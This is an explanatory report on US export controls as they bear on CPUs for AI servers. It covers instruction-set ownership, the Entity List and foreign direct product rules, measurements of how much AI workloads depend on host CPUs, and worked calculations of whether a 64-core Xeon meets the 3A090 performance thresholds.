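# Export controls on CPUs for AI servers and the limits of restricting open instruction sets

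## What instruction sets, server processors and export controls are

A central processing unit (CPU) is a computer's general-purpose processor, which runs the operating system and ordinary programs. Servers built for artificial intelligence also contain accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the matrix arithmetic of AI much faster than a CPU can. A CPU, called the host processor in this role, directs the accelerators. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators, especially to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Most CPUs face much lighter restrictions. China can also design its own CPUs, including some that use RISC-V, an instruction set that is free for anyone to use.

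People who argue about controlling RISC-V, Arm or "Chinese CPUs" may mean a document, a circuit design, a chip or a whole machine. Different parties own these, and US law treats them differently.

### From instruction set to server

An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the specification of the commands a processor executes. For example, RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* defines 40 instructions for the 32-bit base version of RISC-V. Programs for this version use 32 registers, which are storage slots inside the processor that hold 32 bits each. One of the instructions, ADD, adds the contents of two registers and writes the result to a destination register. If the sum is too large for 32 bits, the processor keeps only the low 32 bits and raises no error, so adding 1 to 4,294,967,295, the largest number that 32 bits can hold, gives 0. The specification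 also defines the pattern of bits that represents ADD in a compiled program.

This is all a programmer needs, and it leaves the choice of circuit to the engineer. A small, cheap processor can use a ripple-carry adder, in which each column waits for the carry from the column to its right, as in addition on paper. A carry-lookahead adder is faster because it uses extra transistors to work out many carries at once. Both circuits return 0 for the sum above, and the same compiled program runs unchanged on either. It can also run without RISC-V hardware, since emulators such as QEMU carry out RISC-V instructions in software on an x86 machine. RISC-V International therefore describes its ISA as a "software-visible interface" to many possible implementations, not as the design of a particular piece of hardware.

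The adder is part of the next layer, the core design. A core is the part of a processor that independently fetches instructions and carries them out. Its design also specifies, among other things, how the core decodes instructions, how many it handles at once and how it predicts which way a program will branch. These choices largely determine how fast the core runs. The design exists as files, which a firm can license, publish or keep private.

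A server CPU is a physical chip that combines many cores with memory circuits, connections to other devices and the wiring that links these parts. Many chip companies own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, for manufacture. A server is a machine with one or more CPUs, memory, storage, network links and, for AI work, accelerators.

One AI server usually contains more than one instruction set. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that makers of specialised AI chips typically develop their own instruction sets, whereas CPU designers tend to adopt an existing one. They do so mainly so that their processors can run existing software. A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm or RISC-V processor, however good its circuits are, because the instructions differ. The x86 add instruction, for example, has a different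 bit pattern, and an x86 processor also records in status flags whether the sum overflowed.

### Who owns each layer

Intel and AMD hold the rights to the x86 instruction set, which AMD licenses from Intel, according to CSET. Each company designs its own cores and does not ordinarily share the designs. A customer who buys an x86 server processor gets a finished chip, with no rights to the instruction set or the core design.

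The British company Arm owns the Arm instruction set and earns its money largely from licences. Some customers license a finished core design from Arm. Others, such as Apple, license the instruction set and design their own cores to implement it. An "Arm processor" may therefore contain a core designed by Arm or by the company whose name is on the chip.

RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now maintained by RISC-V International, a nonprofit body in Switzerland. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, puts the membership at more than 4,000 across 70 countries. It stresses that members develop the specification together, and anyone may use it without paying royalties, but members do not have to share the circuits they build to implement it. A company can keep its RISC-V core as secret as Intel's latest x86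 core, though some groups choose to publish their core designs.

Firms can also change the open instruction set, within limits. Only RISC-V International defines the standard extensions, which are optional groups of instructions that a designer can add to the base. It reserves part of the encoding space for vendors' own instructions, so a Chinese or American firm can add some without asking permission, but software written for them may not run on other firms' chips.

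| Layer | x86 | Arm | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Intel and AMD | Arm, which licenses it | Open standard, maintained by RISC-V International |
| Core design | Intel and AMD, each for its own cores | Arm, or a licensee that designs its own | Whoever designs the core, and may publish, license or withhold it |
| Finished chip | Intel or AMD sells it | Usually a licensee sells it | The company that commissioned it sells or uses it |
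| Server | The operator that buys it | The operator that buys it | The operator that buys it |

### How a US export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. An exporter first determines whether the EAR apply to an item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to everything inside the United States and to US-origin items wherever they are. They also apply to foreign-made goods if controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations, and to some goods made abroad with US technology. An item within this scope is "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS has jurisdiction over it. Other provisions determine whether it needs a licence, though people often take the phrase to mean that it does.

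The exporter then classifies the item using the BIS Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical characteristics. Entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips that meet certain performance thresholds, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are labelled EAR99. The entry and the destination together determine whether the shipment needs a licence and whether a licence exception applies.

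A licence requirement allows exports that BIS approves. BIS judges each application under a stated review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. It can change the policy without changing the list entry. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain semiconductors bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed licences for those chips but had a better chance of getting them.

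### Controls on things, recipients, uses and knowledge

A control on an item, such as a list entry, depends on what the item is and where it is going. Such a control is comparatively easy to apply because a seller can measure its own product, but the seller can also redesign the product to fall outside the control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), after BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered China the modified chips as the A800 and H800. BIS controlled those a year later.

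Controls on recipients depend on who takes part in a deal, and the main instrument is the Entity List. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* allows the agency to list a foreign organisation when it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation acts against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. The requirement can cover anything subject to the EAR, including an ordinary server CPU that falls below every performance threshold and that a neighbouring company could import without a licence. It applies when the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user.

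Restricting organisations by name also leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed partnerships with American suppliers. In 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign affiliates at least half-owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension under a trade truce with China. BIS (2025) set the suspension to last one year, until 9 November 2026, unless the agency prolonged it.

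An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the item. According to BIS's general provisions on end users and end uses, the older controls of this kind cover nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. BIS has since added certain supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) also summarises section 744.17, which applies directly to CPUs. That section restricts exports of microprocessors for military end uses and to military end users, but the same processor may be exported to a web-hosting company.

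Uses are harder to verify than products, so these rules commonly depend on whether the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under the EAR, an exporter has knowledge if it is certain of the use or aware that it is highly probable. An exporter that ignores obvious warning signs can still be liable, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the standard limits companies' liability for where their goods end up.

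Controls on knowledge in the everyday sense cover technical information and software, such as the files that describe a core, the instructions for manufacturing a chip and the programs engineers use to design one. BIS can impose such controls quickly, as it did in 2025 when it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. For the adder, such a control could apply to the private design files of a fast circuit, but probably not to the definition of ADD, which is on a public website, because the EAR exclude most published information.

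### Goods made outside the United States

Many advanced chips never enter the United States. A Chinese company might design a CPU in Shanghai and have a Taiwanese foundry make it with no American parts. The US claims jurisdiction over some of these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which is in practice a family of rules. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains that the EAR may apply to goods produced overseas with US technology.

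A chip qualifies if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Each version of the rule adds a condition about the destination or the customer. Under the version that BIS wrote for Huawei in 2020, the finished CPU becomes subject to the EAR if the Shanghai company in the example has the same Entity List designation as Huawei and the foundry uses American equipment of the specified kind. The foundry may then need a licence to deliver it. If the company is not listed and the CPU falls outside the entries for advanced computing, that version of the rule does not apply, even to a CPU with the same circuits made in the same factory.

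The rule extends the other controls rather than replacing them. It applies worldwide to advanced computing items, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is effective in practice because foundries depend on American tools. A factory that could do without those tools would not fall under U.S. jurisdiction on this basis.

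### What the controls are for

The rules of 7 October 2022 introduced controls on advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rules were intended to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them, curtail the AI applications that depend on them, and preserve the American lead. Officials also cited China's policy of turning commercial technology to military use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, cites the danger that trained models could help to develop weapons, support cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The rule adds a control on use for data centres abroad that supply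 large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster interprets the purpose more broadly, as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, civilian as well as military. However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, which suggests that BIS does not object to every civilian use.

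Export controls on computing power have focused on accelerators. CSET found that the controls of 2022 and 2023 concentrated on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and left instruction sets alone except in narrow circumstances. Trade in CPUs has continued. In June 2026, *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* (James, 2026) reported that Nvidia was encouraging Chinese customers to order its Vera server CPU, for shipment as early as August, while its GPU sales to the country remained frozen. Chinese cloud companies were reportedly testing more than 300 Vera servers overseas. Do controls on accelerators leave a gap if CPUs can mostly be traded freely, and could the United States close it?

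## How the CPU moves data in an AI server

Whether trade in CPUs weakens the controls on accelerators depends partly on how much an accelerator can do when CPUs are slow or scarce. In most servers, the CPU chooses training data, answers web requests and runs databases, or at least starts these tasks, because the accelerator does not do them on its own. However, engineers have found ways to keep the CPU out of several steps.

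At some steps, the CPU processes the data on its own cores. At others, it only issues a command and another device does the work. Some steps can bypass the CPU, with two other devices exchanging data directly.

### A training batch

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The accelerators process a batch of data, calculate how wrong the model's predictions were and adjust its weights (the numbers it learns).

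*CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), a survey of server processors for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how CPUs store training data, divide them into shards and index them for the GPU cluster. During training, a program on the CPU picks the next samples and sends a read request to the drive. The drive then copies the samples into main memory by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device writes to memory without the CPU handling each byte.

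Depending on the type of data, the CPU may have to process it as well as move it. Engineers usually convert text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model reads, before training begins, but images need more work for every batch. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) list image decoding and augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures, among the CPU's tasks. They cite work by Mohan and others from 2022 that had already noted the CPU overhead of preparing data. According to Wong and Patel, chip designers are now building more circuits for decoding media into GPUs.

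Next, the batch has to reach the accelerator's memory. The CPU issues a copy command and a DMA engine moves the bytes, usually over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a CPU and other devices. Text is so compact that this takes almost no time. A batch of 4 million tokens, at four bytes each, is 16 megabytes, which a PCIe 5.0 link can carry in a quarter of a millisecond.

The CPU then launches the accelerator's work by queuing small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The CPU can queue the next kernel before the accelerator finishes the current one, so with large training batches it can usually keep the queue from running empty.

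Large models need many accelerators, which must repeatedly combine their results. In a common operation called AllReduce, every accelerator contributes a set of numbers and receives the sum of all the sets. Inside a server, the numbers can travel over a direct link between GPUs, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Between servers, a network card can read and write GPU memory directly. The data then bypass the CPU and its memory, but in most software, a CPU process still starts each exchange.

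The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other state from which it can resume after a crash. Normally, the CPU has the data copied from the GPU to main memory, packs it into files and sends them to storage. With direct transfer between GPU and storage, the data can skip main memory.

### A chatbot request

A chatbot request involves much less data but needs the CPU more often. Chung and colleagues describe the steps in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. A web server on the CPU receives the text, and a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The CPU does this splitting, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. A scheduler, also on the CPU, groups the request with others and passes the plan to worker processes. Each GPU has one worker process, which launches its kernels.

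In the first phase, prefill, the GPUs process the whole prompt and produce the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, they generate the rest one token at a time. After each token, the CPU checks whether the answer is complete or contains a tool call, and then launches the next step. Engineers can reduce the launch overhead with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it after a single command, but the CPU still has to issue that command for every token.

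The key-value cache holds intermediate results for the tokens the model has already processed. In long sessions, the serving program can reuse it for over 95 per cent of the input at each turn, so the GPU processes only the new input. When GPU memory runs short, the cache can move to the CPU's main memory. Wong and Patel give this as a reason Nvidia designed its Grace CPU with a very fast link to the GPU.

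Tokenisation does not benefit from the cache. In vLLM and the similar program SGLang, the CPU converts the whole conversation into tokens again at every turn, because the program needs the tokens to look up the cache. Chung and colleagues measured this with requests that each added 256 new tokens to a stored conversation. For the longest conversations and largest batches, tokenisation took up to about 80 per cent of the wait for the first token.

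### Moving 140 GB of weights

Model weights take up far more space than text. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). One PCIe 5.0 lane carries 32 billion bits per second in each direction. An accelerator usually has 16 lanes, which together carry 512 billion bits, or 64 GB, per second. At that rate, transferring the weights would take about 2.2 seconds. Real transfers take a little longer because some of the bits are overhead.

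Nvidia's Grace Hopper module instead joins the Grace CPU to a GPU over a direct link, NVLink-C2C. *BOOST* (2026), a study of reading CPU memory and GPU memory at the same time, gives the link's bandwidth as 419 gibibytes per second, or about 450 GB per second. At that rate, transferring the weights takes 0.31 seconds.

| Path | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One drive on four PCIe 5.0 lanes | 16 | 8.8 seconds |
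| PCIe 5.0 link with 16 lanes | 64 | 2.2 seconds |
| NVLink-C2C | 450 | 0.31 seconds |
| The Grace Hopper GPU's own memory | 3,990 | 0.035 seconds |

The example compares speeds only. The GPU in the *BOOST* tests has 96 GB of memory, so it could not hold this model. An operator might split the weights across eight GPUs, each with its own PCIe link. Each link would then carry 17.5 GB, which takes 0.27 seconds if storage and main memory can keep up.

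A server loads its weights once and may then run for days, so the faster link saves about two seconds per start. The difference becomes important if the GPU has to read the weights continually from the CPU's memory. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a single user would get at most one token every 2.2 seconds over PCIe, about three per second over NVLink-C2C and 28 per second from the GPU's own memory. Operators therefore keep the weights in GPU memory if they fit.

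### Ways around the CPU

Taking the CPU out of the data path is easier than doing without its commands. Direct storage-to-GPU transfer, such as Nvidia's GPUDirect Storage, moves data from the drive to GPU memory without first copying it to main memory, but a program on the CPU still requests the transfer. Direct network-to-GPU transfer commonly works the same way.

Chung and colleagues describe several newer systems that let the GPU issue the commands. In ARK, GPU threads control DMA operations, and Nvidia's NVSHMEM library lets GPUs start communication with one another. Persistent kernels keep running on the GPU and take new work from a queue there, which avoids a separate launch for each step. Other projects have moved tokenisation to GPUs or to programmable network hardware. However, vLLM and PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models, still rely on the CPU for coordination.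 Engineers would have to restructure the serving program to use persistent kernels.

Bypassing the host CPU often means using a smaller processor somewhere else. A data processing unit (DPU), for example, is a network card with its own processor cores, which can take over networking, storage and security tasks from the host. These cores are general-purpose, and those in Nvidia's BlueField DPUs use the Arm instruction set. Chung and colleagues also point out that Nvidia's GPUs already contain a small control processor based on RISC-V, which could take over some of the host's coordination.

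### When GPUs have too few CPU cores

Chung and colleagues also tested the effect of having few CPU cores. They ran three language models on four or eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and varied the number of Intel cores, from one more than the number of GPUs up to eight per GPU. They sent a steady load of requests of up to 114,000 tokens and measured how long a separate, shorter request waited for its first token. When the load consisted of long prompts, the wait with the fewest cores was 1.47 to 7.11 times as long as with ample cores. Some set-ups with too few cores did not answer within the 200-second limit.

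The duration of the GPUs' computing kernels changed by less than 1 per cent between 6 and 32 CPU cores, but communication between GPUs took 3.47 times as long with 6 cores. An AllReduce cannot finish until every GPU has joined, so if one CPU process is a millisecond late, all the other GPUs sit idle for that millisecond.

The largest slowdowns come from the smallest set-up, an extreme case because it had fewer cores than vLLM had processes. vLLM needs at least two more processes than there are GPUs. With one core per process, the wait was still 2.63 times as long on average as with ample cores. With a faster tokeniser, the smallest set-up handled a load at which it had previously failed, but it still took 2.13 times as long as the set-up with ample cores and failed at a higher load.

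Chung and colleagues found such shortages in job records from two university clusters, where some users had requested a single core for four or eight GPUs. The problem was common where users shared a server and rare where a job had a whole server to itself. It is therefore often an allocation mistake, which an operator can correct without buying a better CPU.

### The CPU's share of an agent's time

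An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent's logic runs mainly on CPUs and sends model calls to a separate serving system.

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, first circulated as *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, measured where the time goes. They ran five agents on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had a 72-core Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. For four of the agents, work on the CPU took a large part of the total time:

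| Agent's task | Work on the CPU | Share of total time, slower GPU | Share of total time, faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Searching a 115 GB collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry with heavy molecules | Calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Writing software | Running code and commands | 25–38% | Up to 65% |

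The fifth agent solved mathematics problems with an outside calculator service. The model took about 88 per cent of the total time on the slower GPU and 77 per cent on the faster one. A faster GPU shortens the model's part of a task, so the CPU's share of the total time tends to rise.

The shares depend heavily on the choice of tools. The document search found the closest entries by comparing the query with every entry in the collection, whereas many systems use a faster approximate index. The web agent summarised pages with an older statistical method that runs on the CPU, although a language model could have done it on the GPU. With medium-sized molecules, the chemistry agent spent more than half its time on the model. Two of the paper's five authors work for Intel, which sells CPUs. Still, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined ten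 agent applications, also concluded that serving systems must speed up the tools as well as the model.

### Why demand for CPUs rose in 2026

Agents have increased demand for CPUs in deployment and in training. A deployed agent searches, queries databases and runs code, often far more intensively than a person would. In training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. If the task is to write a program, CPUs must compile and run every attempt to test whether it works. Wong and Patel reported in February 2026 that leading AI laboratories were running out of CPUs for this purpose and competing with cloud companies for ordinary x86 servers.

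Sales figures fit this account. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes accelerators, reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter. Server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said agents were becoming "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying* (Tom's Hardware) reported that server CPU prices had risen by up to 20 per cent since March. By July, Intel and AMD were reportedly locking Chinese buyers into long-term commitments (Hsiao, 2026, *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*).

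Published ratios of CPUs to accelerators differ widely, mainly because sources count different things. Inside an AI server, one CPU typically directs two to four accelerators. Wong and Patel list one Nvidia Vera CPU for two Rubin GPUs, one AMD Venice CPU for four MI455X GPUs and one Amazon Graviton5 CPU for four Trainium3 chips. Servers with Google's TPUv7 use two x86 CPUs for eight accelerators. CSET had earlier written that a single CPU often coordinates four or more AI chips.

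Forecasts of a much higher ratio of CPUs to GPUs usually include CPUs outside these servers. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in April 2026 that the ratio had moved from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and would approach parity, according to TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU*. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) explains that agents create demand for separate racks of CPU servers alongside the GPU racks. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a ratio of about one to six by power.

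TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* forecasts between one and two GPUs per CPU. It also cites Arm's estimate that data centres will need 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt when AI agents are in wide use, up from 30 million. At roughly 3 watts per core, 120 million cores would draw 360 megawatts, more than a third of the gigawatt and a much larger share than at Fairwater. Intel, AMD and Arm all benefit if customers believe such forecasts.

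### Is the CPU a chokepoint?

The growth in demand for CPUs may give the United States a way to hold back Chinese AI by restricting them, but only if AI servers need a CPU, a slower CPU greatly reduces performance, and additional or older CPUs cannot make up for the loss.

The first premise is true of today's systems. Even if all the data bypass the host, some processor has to run the operating system, receive requests and execute the agents' tools. But this shows only that an AI data centre needs CPUs of some kind.

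The second premise holds for some workloads, and the best evidence concerns kernel launches. In PyTorch's ordinary mode, a single CPU thread launches kernels one at a time. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) counted about 850 launches per token for a small dense model and 9,300 for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts. Each launch took at least 4.7 microseconds, so launches alone took OLMoE about 44 milliseconds per token, and its GPU was busy only 15.5 per cent of the time.

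Vellaisamy and colleagues then compared two servers with different Intel CPUs. The server with the newer CPU spent 10 to 29 per cent less time preparing and launching kernels and finished up to 14 per cent sooner, although its GPU had a lower clock speed. The GPUs were different models, which complicates the comparison, but GPU computation took about the same time or slightly longer on the newer server, so the CPU is the likely cause of the speedup.

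These tests used small models and at most a few requests at a time. With more requests in a batch, the GPU does more work per launch. For GPT-2, an older, smaller model, going from one request to 16 raised the GPU's computing time from 1.7 to 15.4 milliseconds, while the CPU's overhead stayed between 5.0 and 5.5 milliseconds. When a dense model processed four longer prompts together, the newer CPU brought a gain of only 5 per cent. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (Vellaisamy, Labonte and colleagues, 2025) found that even Grace Hopper, a modern host with a fast link, took roughly 400 to 500 nanoseconds longer per launch than the x86 servers.

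In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues tested how clock speed affects the CPU's part of an agent's work. They recorded a model's replies in 39 command-line tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop CPU, so that the agent issued the same commands each time. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, an increase of 120 per cent, made the CPU's part of a typical task 1.154 times as fast with one agent and 1.341 times as fast with eight agents at once. Doubling the memory speed made a difference of about 1 per cent or less.

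The effect on the whole task is smaller, because the model's part takes as long as before. If the CPU accounts for a share *f* of the total time and its work takes *s* times as long, the whole task takes 1 + *f*(*s* − 1) times as long. Raj and colleagues found that the CPU accounted for 25 to 65 per cent of the time in software-writing tasks. The slower clock would therefore lengthen a task by about 4 to 10 per cent with one agent and 9 to 22 per cent with eight. These are rough estimates that combine results from different machines. An older core would probably do worse, because it also does less work per clock cycle.

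The third premise is the weakest, because most of the CPU's work can run in parallel. Different cores can run different agents, check different attempts in reinforcement learning or tokenise different requests. If a core at 2.5 gigahertz takes 1.341 times as long per task, about 11 such cores can complete as many tasks in a given time as eight at 5.5 gigahertz, though each user waits longer. Agents that share a chip slow one another down, as Adiletta and colleagues also found, but the extra cores can be in other machines, since agents already send their model calls to a separate system.

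Extra cores are also cheap compared with GPUs. Chung and colleagues calculate that adding 16 virtual cores to an Amazon server with eight H100 GPUs would raise its rental price of $55.04 per hour by $0.80, or about 1.5 per cent. Better scheduling can also help. On a machine with only 16 cores, Raj and colleagues set separate limits for requests that mainly needed the CPU and those that mainly needed the GPU. Under heavy load, this cut the typical delay for the GPU requests by up to a factor of ten, with little effect on the others.

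More cores do not speed up a single thread that launches kernels, and Chung and colleagues found that they only halved the longest delays in passing the schedule to the GPU workers. The case for a chokepoint is therefore strongest for mixture-of-experts models that serve few users at a time and must respond quickly. Even there, operators can often merge kernels or replay them with CUDA Graphs. The case is weakest for agents' tools and reinforcement learning, which account for much of the new demand. None of these experiments used a Chinese CPU or accelerator, so the size of the penalty for a fully Chinese server is uncertain.

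A severe shortage of all CPUs would do more damage than the loss of the fastest ones, since agents need so many cores. To create such a shortage, the United States would have to restrict ordinary server processors too. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, told Reuters in June 2026 (carried by The Standard) that it would be nearly impossible to ban CPUs for AI by setting performance thresholds: "They would have to limit everything." Haas has a commercial interest, as Arm had just announced the Chinese company ByteDance as a customer for its own server CPU, but the measurements support the point that AI can use quite ordinary CPUs.

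## When a CPU counts as a controlled chip

Some server CPUs exceed the US performance threshold in entry 3A090, although BIS wrote it with accelerators in mind. Whether a CPU meets the threshold depends on how much arithmetic it can do, how much silicon it uses and, for slower chips, whether its maker sells it for data centres.

### The formula and the thresholds

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the whole entry. It defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

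TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, the step that matrix multiplication repeats. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

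If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated for any of them. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, using the highest rate that is theoretically possible, even if no real program reaches it.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing). The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, which all current server CPUs use. BIS added this measure in October 2023 because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power by combining many small chips, each below the TPP limit.

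| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

None of the four changes that Morrison Foerster list in the November 2026 rule alters these figures.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This exempts most gaming and desktop chips. BIS has left the phrase vague, and the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Rules* that the April 2024 corrections did not clarify it. The distinction is unclear for CPUs too. AMD sells its Threadripper PRO 9995WX for workstations, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter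 GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the top server and data-centre CPUs of 2025.

It is also unclear whether BIS meant the entry to cover CPUs. A note lists the types of chip that 3A090 includes, such as GPUs, neural processors and co-processors, but it does not list CPUs. CSET points out that BIS did name CPUs in a separate anti-terrorism entry, which it updated at the same time. CSET infers that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs under 3A090 or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for some years.

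CSET concludes that a CPU above the thresholds needs a licence as the rule stands. The entry covers any integrated circuit with one or more digital processing units, which describes every CPU, and the list of types gives only what the entry "includes". The next note offers some support for an exemption because it refers to chips "excluded" under the list, as if a chip missing from the list were outside the entry. CSET's reading is still the safer one for an exporter.

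### The sum for a 64-core Xeon

CPUs have begun to reach the thresholds because designers have added circuits for AI arithmetic. Intel's version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), is a unit in each core that multiplies small matrices. It can do 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle, counted as 2,048 operations in datasheets. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many, so the TPP is the same.

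The Xeon Platinum 8592+, which Intel released in late 2023, has 64 such cores. Intel lists three clock speeds for it: a base speed of 1.9 gigahertz (GHz), a boost of 2.9 GHz with all cores active, and a maximum of 3.9 GHz, which only a few cores can reach at once. At 2.9 GHz, the sum is:

- 2,048 operations × 64 cores × 2.9 billion cycles per second = 380.1 trillion operations per second
- 380.1 × 8 bits = a TPP of 3,041
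- 3,041 ÷ about 1,530 square millimetres = a performance density of 2.0

Both results are in the range of 3A090.b. With the other clock speeds, the same chip gives:

| Clock speed | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.9 GHz | 1,992 | 1.3 | Below the thresholds |
| All-core boost, 2.9 GHz | 3,041 | 2.0 | 3A090.b |
| Maximum, 3.9 GHz | 4,089 | 2.7 | 3A090.b |

The chip reaches both thresholds at about 2.33 GHz, between its base speed and its all-core boost. Its TPP passes 2,400 at 2.29 GHz, but its density is still just under 1.6 at that speed. The die area is an outside estimate, but only a large error would change the result at the all-core boost, where the density drops below 1.6 only if the dies cover more than 1,900 square millimetres.

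The rule favours using a boost speed, because it calls for the theoretical maximum, which it defines as the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its documentation. That definition is enough for a GPU, whose maker advertises a figure in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), but CPU makers rarely advertise one. Multiplying the maximum clock by 64 cores overstates performance, because the chip cannot run all of them at that speed at once. Even the all-core boost speed tends to be too high, since Xeons usually slow down when their matrix units are busy. CSET used the all-core boost where it could find one and the base speed otherwise, and urged BIS to set a standard method.

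BIS (2023) rewrote 3A090 partly to simplify the calculation, after a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The new formula is simple enough, but the result for this Xeon still depends on a choice the formula does not specify.

### Which CPUs have crossed the line

CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs, against the thresholds. It found four processors that might need a full licence for China: three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy and Tesla's D1. Another 13, all Intel Xeons for data centres, appeared to qualify for an expedited route. CSET could not find the die area of some chips, so it could not calculate their density.

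The four at the top matter little to the trade in server CPUs. Tesla designed the D1 to train its own driving software and did not offer it as a server processor. The chip is closer to an accelerator than to a host CPU. By Tesla's figures, it performs 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,792. The figures for the Prodigy come from its developer, the start-up Tachyum, which has repeatedly postponed the chip. In November 2025 Tachyum was still announcing new specifications for a version on a 2-nanometre process, and no outside laboratory had published measurements of a finished Prodigy. Because the rule relies on manufacturers' claims, a processor's claimed performance can exceed the threshold before anyone can buy it.

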